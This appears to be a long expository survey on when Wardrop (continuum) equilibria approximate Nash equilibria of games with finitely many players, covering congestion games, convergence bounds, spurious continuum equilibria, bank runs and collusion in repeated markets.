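When σ is 1, the right-hand side is the limit of Harks's condition for large n. When σ is 1 per cent, any power up to 20 is allowed, and the restriction on curvature disappears as σ approaches zero. The condition rules out two different equilibria that both have such small shares, but there could still be another in which some player has a large share of a resource.

A player with a small share of the total weight can still have a large share of one resource. A company with one per cent of all traffic may be the only user of a minor road. The three companies in the triangle have equal weights, but each dominates its own line. Harks's construction for n players extends this pattern to n resources, so adding players also adds resources for them to dominate. If the network stays the same while the companies become smaller, no company can keep a large share of a busy road.

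### When load moves one for one

The detour in the triangle replaces one unit of load on the direct line with a unit on each of two other lines, whereas on parallel roads a unit that leaves one road moves to just one other. *Uniqueness, Proximity, and Scaling in Atomic Splittable Polymatroid Congestion Games* (Harks, November 2026) proved that a broad generalisation of parallel roads always has a unique equilibrium. Costs may differ between players and rise arbitrarily steeply, as long as they are smooth, strictly increasing and convex.

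The generalisation concerns strategy sets called polymatroid bases. Each player has a fixed total load to place, and every group of resources has a ceiling on how much of that load it can take. The ceilings must have diminishing returns, so adding a resource to a large group raises the ceiling by no more than adding it to a smaller group within the large one. On parallel roads, the only restriction is the total. Harks and Timmermans give the example of companies that store goods from several areas, where only certain depots can serve each area. Another is a company that must keep several offices connected and spreads its traffic over different sets of links, each with just enough links to connect all the offices.

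The proof again compares two equilibria. If the loads differ, some resources have a lower total load in the first equilibrium, and some player places less load in total across these resources in the first equilibrium than in the second. Harks shows that this player can shift load towards some of them in the first equilibrium and make the reverse shift in the second. The first shift adds load only where both the total and the player's own load are lower in the first equilibrium, so marginal cost is lower there too. It removes load only where marginal cost is higher in the first equilibrium. At least one of the two shifts would therefore lower the player's cost, which is impossible in equilibrium.

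The difficulty was to show that a suitable shift always exists. Suppose one plan connects offices 1 to 4 with the links 12, 13 and 24, and another connects them with 14, 23 and 34. Suppose also that the links 12, 14 and 23 each have a lower total load in the first equilibrium than in the second. The player would have to exchange 13 or 24 for 14 or 23 in the first plan and make the reverse exchange in the second. Each of the four single exchanges disconnects an office in one of the plans, but exchanging both 13 and 24 for both 14 and 23 keeps the offices connected in both plans.

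Harks and Timmermans proved uniqueness for the polymatroids in which single exchanges are enough, but left the others open. Harks then proved uniqueness for the rest, using an older theorem by Greene on exchanging several elements at once. Harks and Timmermans also showed that uniqueness cannot be guaranteed far beyond this kind of structure. If there are at least three players and none of their sets of options has the one-for-one exchange property of a matroid, one can relabel the resources so that the game has several equilibria.

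### Finding the equilibrium

The November paper also gives an efficient algorithm that computes the exact equilibrium when costs are affine and increasing. Costs may differ between players, but the ceilings must be whole numbers. The algorithm first finds an equilibrium in which players must place their load in large packets, then halves the packet size and repeats.

The algorithm is fast because equilibria for successive packet sizes are close together, and each stage only has to correct the previous result slightly. With n players, m resources and packets of sizes k and h, the two equilibrium loads on any resource differ by at most a constant times nm²(k + h), regardless of the cost coefficients. Once the packets are small enough, the algorithm can identify the exact fractions that make up the equilibrium. By a similar bound, if every ceiling changes by at most Δ, the load on each resource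 changes by at most a constant times nm²Δ.

Harks cites a proof by Klimm and Warode that finding an equilibrium on general networks is PPAD-complete even with affine costs, if those costs differ between companies. This means it is among the hardest problems in a class whose members always have a solution but no known efficient general method. Finding a mixed Nash equilibrium of a finite game is another of these hardest problems. If all companies have the same affine costs, the potential described earlier makes an equilibrium easy to find on any network.

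For nonlinear costs, Bhaskar and Lolakapuri proved that it is NP-hard to find an equilibrium that meets an extra requirement, such as a limit on cost. Such a requirement makes a difference only when there may be several equilibria.

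## How quickly does the difference shrink as players get smaller?

A Wardrop equilibrium may be called a good approximation to a Nash equilibrium because no player would gain much by deviating from the Wardrop profile, because the two equilibria have nearly the same aggregate, or because each player does nearly the same thing in both. These claims need different assumptions, and the approximation errors can shrink at different rates as players get smaller.

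The matcher game shows that the first claim can hold without the others. When M is even, no player can gain more than 1/M by leaving a Wardrop equilibrium, but the game has no pure Nash equilibrium for it to be close to.

### How much can a player gain?

Suppose that no action is larger than R, and that a player's cost changes by at most L when the aggregate changes by one unit. At a Wardrop equilibrium of M equal players, one of them considers switching from x to y. With the aggregate held fixed, the switch cannot lower the player's cost, by definition. In fact the aggregate moves by (y − x)/M, which is at most 2R/M in size, and this changes the player's cost by at most L times as much. The player therefore gains no more than

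ε = 2RL/M.

Paccagnan and colleagues prove this for all Wardrop equilibria, including those with constraints that link the players, without requiring convex costs. They call it a trivial extension of earlier results for particular games. The same argument gives 2RLw_i for a player of weight w_i.

The bound cannot shrink faster than 1/M in general, because a matcher gains exactly 1/M. In the supply example, though, the gain falls much faster. If outputs range from 0 to 90, R and L are both 90, and the figures per unit of weight are:

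| Equal firms | Wardrop supply minus Nash supply | Most a firm can gain by leaving the Wardrop profile | Bound 2RL/M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 126.6 | 8100 |
| 10 | 2.14 | 8.44 | 1620 |
| 100 | 0.224 | 0.099 | 162 |
| 1000 | 0.0225 | 0.001 | 16.2 |

In the Wardrop profile, each firm's payoff is at its peak for a fixed price. The own-effect term shifts that peak by a distance roughly proportional to the firm's weight w. Near a smooth peak, the gain from moving a small distance to the new peak is proportional to the square of the distance, and here it is 1012.5w²/(1 + 2w). A matcher's payoff has no peak when X is fixed at 1/2, because both of its actions are equally good.

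### What brings the two equilibria together?

For the equilibria themselves to be close, marginal costs have to respond strongly enough when players change their actions. An operator F, the list of all players' marginal costs, is strongly monotone with constant α > 0 if any two profiles x and y satisfy

Σ (F_i(x) − F_i(y))(x_i − y_i) ≥ α Σ (x_i − y_i)².

The own-effect term changes each player's marginal cost slightly, and the players adjust until their marginal costs balance again. A small adjustment is enough if α is large, but a much larger one may be needed if α is close to zero.

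The Nash and Wardrop operators differ by at most L/M for each player. Over all M players, the square root of the sum of the squared differences is at most L/√M. Now put the Nash profile into the Wardrop variational inequality as the alternative, put the Wardrop profile into the Nash one, and add the two. Together with strong monotonicity of either operator, this gives the bound of Paccagnan and colleagues:

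distance between the two profiles ≤ L/(α√M).

The factor √M can make the convergence look slower than it is. The distance on the left is the square root of a sum of M squared differences, so it grows with M even if each player's difference stays the same. Dividing by √M gives the root-mean-square difference per player, which is at most L/(αM). The gap between the two average actions is no larger than this root-mean-square difference, so both shrink at least as fast as 1/M if α does not depend on M.

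In the supply example, the Wardrop operator has α = 1, so the bound on each firm's difference is 90/M. The true difference is 45/(2M + 1), or about 22.5/M. The bound shrinks at the right rate but is about four times too large.

The constant α matters as much as the number of players. Suppose a hundred equal firms face the price 90 − X and have production costs of x²/200 + kx per unit of weight, where k is 0 for half of them and 0.3 for the rest. The cheaper firms supply about 104 and the others 74 at the Wardrop equilibrium, compared with about 96 and 81 at the Nash equilibrium. Total supply is nearly the same, at 89.0 and 88.1, but the gap between the two kinds of firm is half as large at the Nash equilibrium. Here α is 0.01, so αM is only 1 and the bound on individual actions is almost uninformative.

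Paccagnan and colleagues note that often only one of the two operators has the monotonicity their algorithms need. When a player's cost is its own cost plus price times quantity, the Wardrop operator is strongly monotone if own costs are strongly convex and the price does not fall with use. The Nash operator may need a further condition, such as an affine price. The distance bound is then useful because it limits how far the equilibrium the algorithms cannot find is from the one they can.

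### When players have no costs of their own

Road users often care only about travel time. If travel times are fixed, a company does not care how its lorries are divided between two equally fast roads, so the Wardrop operator is not strongly monotone in the individual actions. The Nash operator may be strongly monotone, but only because of the own-effect term. Its strong monotonicity constant α then shrinks like 1/M, so the bound L/(αM) no longer shrinks as M grows.

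Paccagnan and colleagues prove a separate bound for this case. If the price or travel time is itself strongly monotone in the aggregate, with constant α, then

|X_N − X_W| ≤ √(2RL/(αM)),

where X_N and X_W are the Nash and Wardrop aggregates. In the proof, α times the squared gap is at most an average of own-effect terms, which is no larger than 2RL/M. Taking the square root leaves a rate of 1/√M.

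The actual difference can shrink faster than the bound. In the earlier example of two roads with travel times X_A and X_B + 1/2, if M equal companies share the traffic, the Nash load on A is 1/(4(M + 1)) below the Wardrop load of 3/4. With a hundred companies, the bound on the gap is 0.1 for each road, while the true gap is about 0.0025.

An individual company may behave differently in the two equilibria. In the Nash equilibrium, every company sends nearly three-quarters of its fleet down A when M is large. If M is divisible by four, there is also a Wardrop equilibrium in which three-quarters of the companies send their whole fleets down A and the rest send theirs down B. These two profiles remain very different however many companies there are. The profile with undivided fleets is still an approximate Nash equilibrium, since a company that diverts a quarter of its fleet to the other road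 saves only 1/(8M) of an hour per unit of load.

Jacquot and Wan (2018), in *Nonsmooth Aggregative Games with Coupling Constraints and Infinitely Many Classes of Players*, prove a general theorem that makes this distinction. If marginal costs respond strongly to differences in individual actions, the Nash equilibria of suitable finite games converge to the Wardrop equilibrium of the continuum player by player. If marginal costs respond strongly only to differences in the aggregate, the theorem guarantees only that the aggregate converges. The theorem also covers constraints on the aggregate and cost functions with kinks. Its bound depends on how much the own-effect term can change any player's marginal cost, and this amount has to vanish.

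### Unequal weights

So far M has stood for both the number of players and the inverse of their weight. When weights differ, the number of players says little about how close the equilibria are. For any weights that sum to 1, the gap in total supply in the supply example is

45H/(2 − H), where H = Σ w_i²/(1 + w_i).

If all the weights are small, this is about 22.5 Σ w_i². With market shares in place of weights, the sum of squares is the Herfindahl index, which economists use to measure concentration. For M firms, the index is lowest when their shares are equal, and its value is then 1/M.

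In the two ten-firm markets from the beginning, Nash supply is 2.1 below the Wardrop level when the firms are equal, and 12.5 below when one firm has 91 per cent of the capacity and the other nine have 1 per cent each. The second gap is closer to the gap for a single firm (15) than to the gap for two equal firms (9).

Adding small firms does little to shrink the gap while a large one remains. If one firm has a tenth of the capacity and 9000 equal firms share the rest, the gap is about 0.21, the same as with 108 equal firms. It would hardly change if the small firms were a continuum. The large firm supplies 41.1 per unit of weight instead of the 45 in the Wardrop prediction, a much larger difference than for the total.

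The sum of squared weights is at least the square of the largest weight and, since the weights add up to 1, at most the largest weight. The gap therefore shrinks to zero exactly when the largest weight does.

### Replicas and diverse players

Convergence theorems have to control concentration, and the simplest way is to copy every player. According to *Approximation and Convergence of Large Atomic Congestion Games* (Cominetti, Scarsini and colleagues, 2020), Haurie and Marcotte (1985) were the first to study this kind of convergence. They considered splittable players on a network where the amount of traffic depends on the travel cost. They divided each player into n replicas, as Milchtaich later did, and proved that the Nash equilibria converge to the Wardrop equilibrium as n grows. Copying divides the sum of squared weights by n, so no player can stay large.

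It also keeps the mix of players fixed, which makes the proof easier but is unlike most real populations. Paccagnan and colleagues allow newcomers to have different costs and available actions, but all players still have equal weight. Jacquot and Wan report that Wan extended Haurie and Marcotte's result to players who divide into unequal parts, and to populations that also include players of weight zero.

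Jacquot and Wan's own theorem for parallel roads begins with a continuum in which every player may have a different set of feasible actions. They divide this continuum into finitely many groups and let one atomic player act for each group. The finite game differs from the continuum in that its players have weight and in that each of them replaces many slightly different players with a single one. Both differences appear in the bound. If μ is the largest weight and δ measures how much the feasible actions differ within a group, then

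(distance between the aggregates)² ≤ (2/c₀)(Bδ + C(R + 1)²μ).

Here c₀ and C are the smallest and largest slopes of the travel-time functions, B is the largest size of the travel times taken together, and R limits the size of an action. If the members of each group are identical, δ is zero and the gap is at most a constant times √μ, a bound in which the number of players does not appear. The Nash equilibria need not be unique, since every sequence of them has the same limit.

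This bound applies only to the aggregate, for the same reason as with the undivided fleets. Jacquot and Wan prove that individual actions converge too if players also have strongly concave preferences over their own actions, such as a wish to stay close to a preferred schedule.

### Players who must choose one road

Players who cannot split their weight may have no pure equilibrium, so a convergence theorem for them has to cover mixed equilibria, in which the load on each road is random. Cominetti and colleagues prove that these random loads approach the fixed loads of a Wardrop equilibrium if the largest weight tends to zero, the total demand for each kind of trip approaches a fixed amount, and costs are continuous and do not fall as load rises. If there are several Wardrop equilibria, different sequences of Nash equilibria may approach different ones.

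A simple example has two identical roads and n players of equal weight, with a total weight of 1. In one equilibrium, everyone tosses a fair coin to choose a road. The load on each road has a mean of 1/2 and a standard deviation of 1/(2√n), which is 0.05 for a hundred players and 0.005 for ten thousand. The game has many other equilibria. If n is even, half the players may take each road. Alternatively, some players may each settle on a road while the rest randomise. In all of these equilibria, the load on each road approaches 1/2 as n grows.

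The proof again uses the sum of squared weights. Players randomise independently, so the variance of the load on any road is at most a quarter of that sum, and it goes to zero as the largest weight does. A player who switches roads also changes each load by at most their own weight. The Nash condition therefore becomes the Wardrop condition in the limit.

If the slopes of the cost functions lie between two positive numbers and do not change too abruptly, the root-mean-square distance between a road's random load and its Wardrop load is at most a constant times √w, where w is the largest weight. This rate is the best possible for mixed equilibria, because when n players of weight 1/n each toss a fair coin to choose between the two roads, the distance is 1/(2√n), which is half of √w. Pure equilibria can be much closer to the Wardrop load. For example, when n is even and half the players take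 each road, the load on each road equals its Wardrop load.

The constant grows without limit as the smallest slope approaches zero, and Cominetti and colleagues give an example with large errors. In one version, 2650 drivers from one town and 2703 from another can either cross a shared bridge or take their own town's bypass. The delay on the bridge equals the number of drivers on it. The delay on each bypass, and on each town's access road to the bridge, is 0.01 times the number of drivers on that road.

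| Drivers who cross the bridge | First town | Second town | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wardrop equilibrium | 0 | 26.5 | 26.5 |
| One Nash equilibrium | 25 | 1 | 26 |

The Wardrop prediction is nearly right about the total traffic on the bridge, because delay there rises steeply with traffic. It is wrong about which drivers cross, because delays on the other roads are almost flat and hardly change when 25 drivers are added or removed. Each of the 5353 drivers is less than 0.02 per cent of the traffic. The error is small compared with all the traffic, but not compared with the traffic on the bridge.

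### Players who may stay at home

A large population can also have few active members at any one time. Cominetti and colleagues model this with players who each have weight 1 and take part with a small probability. As the number of players grows, these probabilities tend to zero while the expected number of active players approaches a constant.

Suppose n people each drive with probability 10/n, and each driver tosses a coin to choose between two identical roads. The number of cars on each road has a binomial distribution, which approaches a Poisson distribution with a mean of 5 as n grows. For large n, the standard deviation stays at about 2.2, and a given road carries ten or more cars about 3 per cent of the time. If infinitely many players of vanishing weight supplied the same ten units of traffic, each road would carry exactly 5 units.

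The Poisson load remains random because an active driver still counts as a whole car among a few others. For the same reason, drivers at equilibrium do not respond to the original cost function c. A driver who takes a road with an average of x other cars expects the cost

E[c(1 + N)],

where N is a Poisson variable with mean x. The 1 is the driver's own car. If the delay equals the load, the expected delay is 1 + x. If it equals the square of the load, the expected delay is 1 + 3x + x². Cominetti and colleagues prove that the average loads in the limit form a Wardrop equilibrium of a nonatomic game with these adjusted costs, as long as c does not grow too fast. The random loads themselves approach Poisson variables with those averages.

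The adjustment can reverse the prediction. Suppose two outer routes join the same endpoints, and each has one stretch where the delay equals the load and another with a constant delay of 1. A link with no delay connects the two routes, so players can also take a zigzag route over both congestible stretches. With a total demand of 1 and vanishing weights, all or nearly all players take the zigzag. If each player has weight 1 and an average of one is active, nobody takes it, because a player's own car adds 1 to the delay on each congestible stretch. The expected traffic then splits equally between the outer routes.

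Real traffic counts resemble the Poisson limit at moderate congestion. Cominetti and colleagues show counts from a road in Dublin, taken in three consecutive ten-minute intervals every Thursday morning for two years. The counts vary from week to week roughly as Poisson variables with the same means would. The model assumes that each potential driver has only a small chance of being on a given road, which is true over a short interval. On busier roads the fluctuations are smaller relative to the mean, because a Poisson variable's standard deviation is the square root of its mean. The standard deviation is 45 per cent of a mean of 5 and about 4.5 per cent of a mean of 500.

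The Poisson limit also gives a foundation to Poisson games, which Roger Myerson introduced in 1998 to study large elections. Myerson assumed that the number of players follows a Poisson distribution, whereas Cominetti and colleagues derive such games as limits of games with finitely many players.

### Convergence through potentials

Some recent theorems assume a potential instead of monotonicity. Machado, Mazanti and Pfeiffer (2025), in *From Nash to Cournot–Nash Equilibria via Γ-Convergence*, study games in which each player's cost includes an average of pairwise interactions with the others, and players' types are drawn at random from a fixed distribution. Both the finite games and the continuum game have potentials, and the finite potentials converge in a way that ensures any limit of their minimisers minimises the continuum potential.

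This result alone covers only Nash equilibria that minimise the potential. Machado and colleagues also show that, when the interaction cost is continuous and bounded, the limit of any convergent sequence of Nash equilibria is an equilibrium of the continuum game, specifically an equilibrium distribution in Mas-Colell's sense.

In 2026, Guo and colleagues used their approximate potentials to prove a related result for games that unfold randomly over time. If the error α of the potential tends to zero as the number of players grows, the limits of its minimisers are exact equilibria of the game with infinitely many players; otherwise they are approximate equilibria. Unlike the result of Machado and colleagues, this one covers only equilibria found by minimising the potential.

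### Computing one equilibrium in place of the other

Convergence also lets researchers compute whichever equilibrium is easier to find and use it to approximate the other. In the applications of Paccagnan and colleagues, only the Wardrop operator is the gradient of a potential function, so standard optimisation methods can find the Wardrop equilibrium. The bounds then limit its distance from a Nash equilibrium.

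Feik, Lanzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Strategically Robust Aggregative Games*, use the Wardrop concept for a finite population from the start. Each player in their model guards against the worst aggregate within a certain distance of the expected one. They assume that a player's own deviation does not move the expected aggregate, since one player has a negligible effect in a large population. The amount of computation their algorithms need does not grow with the number of players, but they attribute this to the aggregative form of the game, in which players respond only to the aggregate. The choice of Wardrop over Nash is therefore justified by the players' small influence, and its accuracy depends on how small that influence is.

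Jacquot and Wan use the approximation in the opposite direction, computing a Nash equilibrium of a game with finitely many players to approximate the Wardrop equilibrium of a continuum. When every player in the continuum is different, the Wardrop equilibrium is hard to compute directly because it solves an infinite-dimensional variational inequality, whereas the Nash equilibrium solves a finite-dimensional one.

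In a later paper, *Nonatomic Aggregative Games with Infinitely Many Types*, Jacquot and Wan (2019) avoid atomic players altogether. Their example is an operator who wants to know how some thirty million French households would shift their electricity use between peak and off-peak hours. The operator cannot observe each household's flexibility but may know how flexibility is distributed across the country. They treat the households as a continuum and sort them into finitely many types. Every household keeps a weight of zero, so the error comes from treating similar households as identical, and a finer division into types reduces it.

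## When does the model with infinitesimal players mislead?

Convergence theorems usually show that equilibria of finite games approach equilibria of the continuum game, but not that every continuum equilibrium is such a limit. They also tend to assume that payoffs vary continuously with the aggregate and that the game is played once. The continuum model can give a wrong answer when it has an equilibrium that finite games don't approach, when payoffs are discontinuous in the aggregate, or when the game is repeated.

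### Equilibria that only the continuum has

Suppose each player chooses x between 0 and 1 and receives xX. In a continuum, everyone choosing 0 is an equilibrium, because X is then zero and a player receives nothing whatever x is. With M equal players, a player who switches from 0 to 1 while the others stay at 0 raises X to 1/M and receives 1/M. A higher x raises the player's payoff whatever the others choose, so for any finite M, the only equilibrium is for everyone to choose 1 and receive 1.

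The zero profile is an ε-Nash equilibrium with ε = 1/M, so the approximation appears to improve as M grows, but no exact equilibrium is near it. This violates the assumption that an approximate equilibrium has an exact one close by. When X is zero, players of weight zero are indifferent between all their actions, and even the smallest influence on X breaks the tie. Smoother payoffs would not help, since xX is already smooth.

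In *Nash and Limit Equilibria of Games with a Continuum of Players*, Carmona (2003) proves that a profile is an equilibrium of the continuum exactly when it is an approximate equilibrium, with a vanishing error, in some sequence of similar finite games. Carmona proposes keeping only "limit equilibria", the limits of exact finite equilibria, to exclude the artefacts. In one of his examples, firms produce at no cost, each can supply up to 2, and the price is 1 minus the average supply. Any profile with an average of 1 is an equilibrium of the continuum, including one where half the firms supply 2 and the rest nothing, because the price is zero and every output earns zero profit. With n firms, each supplies n/(n + 1) in the only equilibrium, so the only limit equilibrium is for every firm to supply 1.

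If there are finitely many actions, every strict equilibrium is a limit equilibrium. (In a strict equilibrium, almost every player would lose by changing action.)

A simpler test is to discard equilibria that rely on weakly dominated actions, which are never better than some other action and sometimes worse. It eliminates the zero profile, because 1 is at least as good as 0 at every X. But Chen, Wu and Xu (2024), in *The equilibrium properties of obvious strategy profiles in games with many players*, give an example of a spurious equilibrium that passes the test. Action b always gives a payoff of 0, and action a gives s(0.9 − s), where s is the share of players who choose a. In a continuum, everyone can choose b in equilibrium, and b is not weakly dominated because a gives a negative payoff when s is above 0.9. In a finite game, the first player to switch to a would get a small positive payoff.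 Chen and colleagues prove that no sequence of equilibria of finite games approaches the profile, even if players may randomise.

Both examples disappear if players can make mistakes. If a small fraction of the continuum chooses at random, X and s are slightly above zero, and everyone else strictly prefers 1 to 0 or a to b.

### A bank run with three equilibria

Some spurious equilibria are harder to spot. Nutz, San Martin and Tan (*Convergence to the Mean Field Game Limit*, 2018) found a class of them in a mean field game, a model in which a continuum of players make decisions over time and each responds to the distribution of the others. The players are bank depositors. Each has a private signal Y of how likely the bank is to fail, and withdraws once Y + cρ reaches the interest rate r, where ρ is the fraction who have already withdrawn and c measures how much withdrawals worry the remaining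 depositors.

Let W(ρ) be the fraction of players who want to withdraw when a fraction ρ has done so. In the continuum, an equilibrium is any ρ with W(ρ) = ρ. In one example, r and c are both 1 and the signals lie between 0 and 1, with most of them near the middle. This example has three equilibria, in which nobody, half or all of the players withdraw.

The slope of W, which is the average number of further depositors whom one withdrawal pushes over the threshold, determines which equilibria are limits of equilibria of finite games. If the slope at an equilibrium is below 1, as it is here when nobody or everyone withdraws, finite games have equilibria nearby with a probability that approaches one as the number of players grows. If the slope is above 1, the equilibrium is not a limit. This is the case here when half the depositors withdraw, where the slope is 2.

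If k of a bank's n depositors withdraw in equilibrium, each of them must want to withdraw given the other k − 1 withdrawals, and each remaining depositor must want to stay given all k. This requires that no signal lie in a certain interval of width c/n. Near one half, this interval contains two signals on average, and the probability that it is empty is only about e⁻², or 13.5 per cent. In simulations with 10,000 depositors, about 12.5 per cent of samples had an equilibrium near one half. In the other samples, every equilibrium was close to one of the extremes.

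A slight change in the signals would move the continuum model's middle equilibrium a little without removing it, so one cannot tell from that model alone that the equilibrium is spurious.

If W touches the line W(ρ) = ρ without crossing it, finite equilibria may or may not approach the equilibrium at that point. Suppose each depositor has an even chance of a high or a low signal. Those with high signals withdraw at once, and those with low signals reach their threshold for withdrawing only when half of all depositors have withdrawn. If fewer than half have high signals, only they need withdraw; otherwise everyone does. Each case occurs about half the time in a large bank. The smallest finite equilibria therefore approach an even chance of two continuum equilibria, one where half withdraw and one where everyone does. No finite equilibria approach the first with certainty.

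Such mixtures are common enough that general theorems have to allow for them. *On the convergence of closed-loop Nash equilibria to the mean field game* (Lacker, 2018) proves that every limit of finite-player equilibria is a "weak" mean field equilibrium, which may contain extra randomness. The paper has only partial results on the converse question of which weak equilibria are limits.

### Equilibria that the continuum loses

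The continuum can also lack an equilibrium that every finite game has. Suppose a town of M residents, where M is even, gets a flood wall if at least half of them contribute. The wall is worth b to each resident, and contributing costs c, which is less than b. If exactly M/2 residents contribute, a contributor who stopped would save c but lose the wall, and the other residents already get the wall without contributing. This is an equilibrium however large M is. In a continuum, no resident can change the share who contribute, so nobody contributes and there is no wall.

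The bound 2RL/M on the gain from deviating assumes continuity, so it does not apply here. At the threshold, each resident's payoff jumps by b however small the change in X.

*Repeated Games with Many Players* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) opens with Hume's argument that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow, because each sees that his own failure would end the project, while a thousand people cannot. But with a sharp threshold, each of the thousand can be as decisive as either neighbour. They may still fail, because when M is at least 4, it is also an equilibrium for nobody to contribute.

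Majority voting has the same kind of jump. Suppose two camps of equal size each have their own candidate, winning is worth v to every member, and voting costs less than v/2. If everyone votes, a coin toss settles the tie. A voter who stayed at home would reduce their camp's chance of winning from one half to zero, so full turnout is an equilibrium however large the camps are. In a continuum, nobody votes. But the full-turnout equilibrium requires camps of exactly equal size. If one camp had a single extra member, voters in the smaller camp would lose anyway and would rather stay at home. The flood wall doesn't require such an exact match because the number of contributors can adjust to the threshold.

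*When Are Agents Negligible?* (Levine and Pesendorfer, 1995) examines conflicts between finite and continuum models, and one of its economic examples is corporate takeovers. Suppose a bidder would raise the value of a company's shares from 50 to 100, and offers 60 for each share if half the shareholders sell. Each shareholder owns one share. With finitely many shareholders, if exactly half sell, a seller who held out would make the bid fail and keep a share worth 50, so selling is better. In a continuum, no single shareholder can make the bid fail. If it were going to succeed, every shareholder would keep a share worth 100 rather than sell it for 60, so the bid fails.

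Smoothing the jump removes the flood-wall equilibrium in large towns. Suppose the wall can be built lower, so that its value rises steadily from zero to b as the share of contributors goes from 49 to 50 per cent. One contribution then adds at most 100b/M to a resident's benefit. If b is twice c, this gain is less than c when M exceeds 200, so nobody contributes.

Uncertainty has a similar effect even when the threshold is sharp. If each payment has a one in ten chance of getting lost, a contributor in a town of a thousand has at most about a 5 per cent chance of being decisive. Contributing is then worthwhile only if b is at least about twenty times c, and the required ratio grows roughly with the square root of M. The equilibrium with decisive contributors remains plausible in a large group only if the threshold is sharp and people know almost exactly how many others will pay, for instance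 because the organisers publish a running total.

When payoffs are continuous, limits of equilibria of games with finitely many players are usually equilibria of the continuum game. Green (1984) proves a theorem on when this holds in *Continuum and finite-player noncooperative models of competition*. A recent example is the result of Machado and colleagues for continuous pairwise costs.

### When one trader can still move the price

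Prices can jump too, even if each trader's preferences are ordinary. Postlewaite and Roberts (1976), in *The Incentives for Price-Taking Behavior in Large Exchange Economies*, asked how much a consumer can gain by misstating demand to influence the price. They proved that the gain vanishes as the economy grows if it grows by replication, or if equilibrium prices respond continuously to small changes in the limiting economy. Cominetti and colleagues note that the gain need not shrink without such a condition.

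A market for lamps shows how this can happen. A thousand sellers have three lamps each, which are worthless to them, and 2999 buyers each want one lamp and would pay up to 10. Because there is one more lamp than there are buyers, competition drives the price to zero. If one seller holds back two lamps, there is one lamp too few, and the price rises to 10. That seller then earns 10 from one lamp instead of nothing from three. The seller would gain just as much in a market with a million sellers and one surplus lamp.

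Replicating the market removes the gain because it also multiplies the surplus. A hundred copies of a market with ten sellers and 29 buyers have a surplus of a hundred lamps, which no single seller can eliminate.

The seller also has to know that the surplus is exactly one lamp. If the number of buyers varies with a standard deviation of 55, each possible surplus has a probability below 1 per cent, so holding back lamps is rarely worthwhile. Rustichini, Satterthwaite and Williams (1994), in *Convergence to Efficiency in a Simple Market with Incomplete Information*, prove a much stronger result for a market with m buyers and m sellers who know only their own valuations. In any equilibrium, the amount by which traders misreport shrinks at least as fast as 1/m, and the resulting inefficiency at least as fast as 1/m². But Cominetti and colleagues cite work in which auctions with private information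 remain inefficient even with many bidders and objects.

### Why repetition matters

Players who meet repeatedly can react to what others did before, so a small player may influence later play even if it has little effect in the current period. In the supply example, equal firms would all earn more if each supplied 30, but any one of them gains by supplying more. Suppose they meet in every period, observe each other's output, and supply 30 until somebody deviates, after which they play the one-shot Nash equilibrium for ever.

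With ten firms, cheating earns a firm 1654 instead of 1350 once, and 1102 instead of 1350 in every later period. It is not worthwhile if the firm values each period's profit at 55 per cent or more of the previous period's. This fraction, the discount factor, hardly has to rise as the firms become smaller:

| Equal firms | Fall in price when one firm cheats | Discount factor needed to deter cheating |
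|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.75 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 0.55 |
| 1000 | 0.03 | 0.57 |
| Continuum, only the price observed | 0 | None is high enough |

A thousand tiny firms can therefore behave like a monopolist, while a continuum of firms that see only the price supplies 45 in every period. The model with infinitesimal players misleads here because it assumes that a player with little effect on the aggregate also has little effect on what others do later. That assumption fails when the other firms punish a small deviation as severely as a large one.

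This is an instance of the folk theorem, which says that sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible payoffs above what each can guarantee alone. According to *Self-enforcing collusion in large dynamic markets* (1984), the theorem continues to hold for repeated Cournot competition in large markets only if demand grows as fast as the number of firms and a condition on prices and costs is met. The supply example keeps demand and total capacity in proportion, so it meets the requirement on demand.

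### How noise makes players negligible again

To enforce their agreement by watching the price, the thousand firms have to notice a fall of 0.03. If the price is exact, they know that somebody cheated and can start a price war even without knowing who it was.

But suppose the price also fluctuates randomly, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Whatever price movements the firms treat as evidence of cheating, one firm's deviation makes those movements at most 1.2 percentage points more likely. With a discount factor of 0.9, a permanent return to the one-shot equilibrium costs a firm about 3030. The expected cost of cheating is therefore at most about 36, while the immediate gain is 448, so the agreement collapses.

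*Noncooperative Price Taking in Large Dynamic Markets* (Green 1982, first published in 1980) used this idea to defend Cournot's view that large markets are competitive. Unless information is extraordinarily precise, firms in a large market cannot observe each other well enough to sustain collusion. Levine and Pesendorfer found that the conflict between finite and continuum models is general in a simple strategic setting, and that it disappears when players observe actions with noise, as long as the aggregate noise does not shrink too quickly as the population grows. With M players, one player's effect on the average is of order 1/M. If players make independent errors, the noise in the average is of order 1/√M, which is large enough to hide a single deviation. Noise of order 1/M² would be too small to hide it.

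Green's result covered only strategies that punish after a trigger event. *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (Pai, Roth and Ullman, 2014) drops this restriction and allows players to receive different private signals. It assumes that the signals satisfy differential privacy, a condition from computer science which here means that no player's action can much change the probability of anything the players observe. For a fixed discount factor, every equilibrium of the repeated game then consists of approximate equilibria of the one-period game. Many natural forms of noise satisfy the condition more tightly as the population grows.

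Noise can make small players negligible even when each of them is observed separately. Fudenberg, Levine and Pesendorfer (1998), in *When Are Nonanonymous Players Negligible?*, proved this for games between one large player and many small ones, if the number of the large player's actions stays bounded. The bound matters because a choice among a few actions cannot depend noticeably on every one of a million people.

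### Where small players keep their influence

Noise makes players negligible only if information about each of them is scarce relative to their patience. Sugaya and Wolitzky give an example in which N players learn only whether everybody cooperated. Without mistakes, a single defection changes this signal, and the same discount factor sustains cooperation in a group of any size. But if each player defects by mistake 1 per cent of the time, an extra defection in a group of a thousand almost never changes the signal, because the other 999 players all avoid mistakes in only about one period in 23,000.

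The general result depends on the number of players N, the discount factor δ, and C, which measures how much one period's signals can reveal about all the players' actions. If every player's action is subject to some independent noise and (1 − δ)N/C is large, players earn on average about what their best immediate choice would give them, and cooperation fails. When the only signal is a noisy market price, C stays bounded as N grows, so cooperation requires the players' patience, measured by 1/(1 − δ), to grow at least in proportion to N.

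If each player generates a separate signal, as with ratings on eBay or Airbnb, C grows with N and a large group need not be more patient than a small one. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that random audits can also sustain cooperation, under conditions stricter than the necessary ones by a factor of only about log N.

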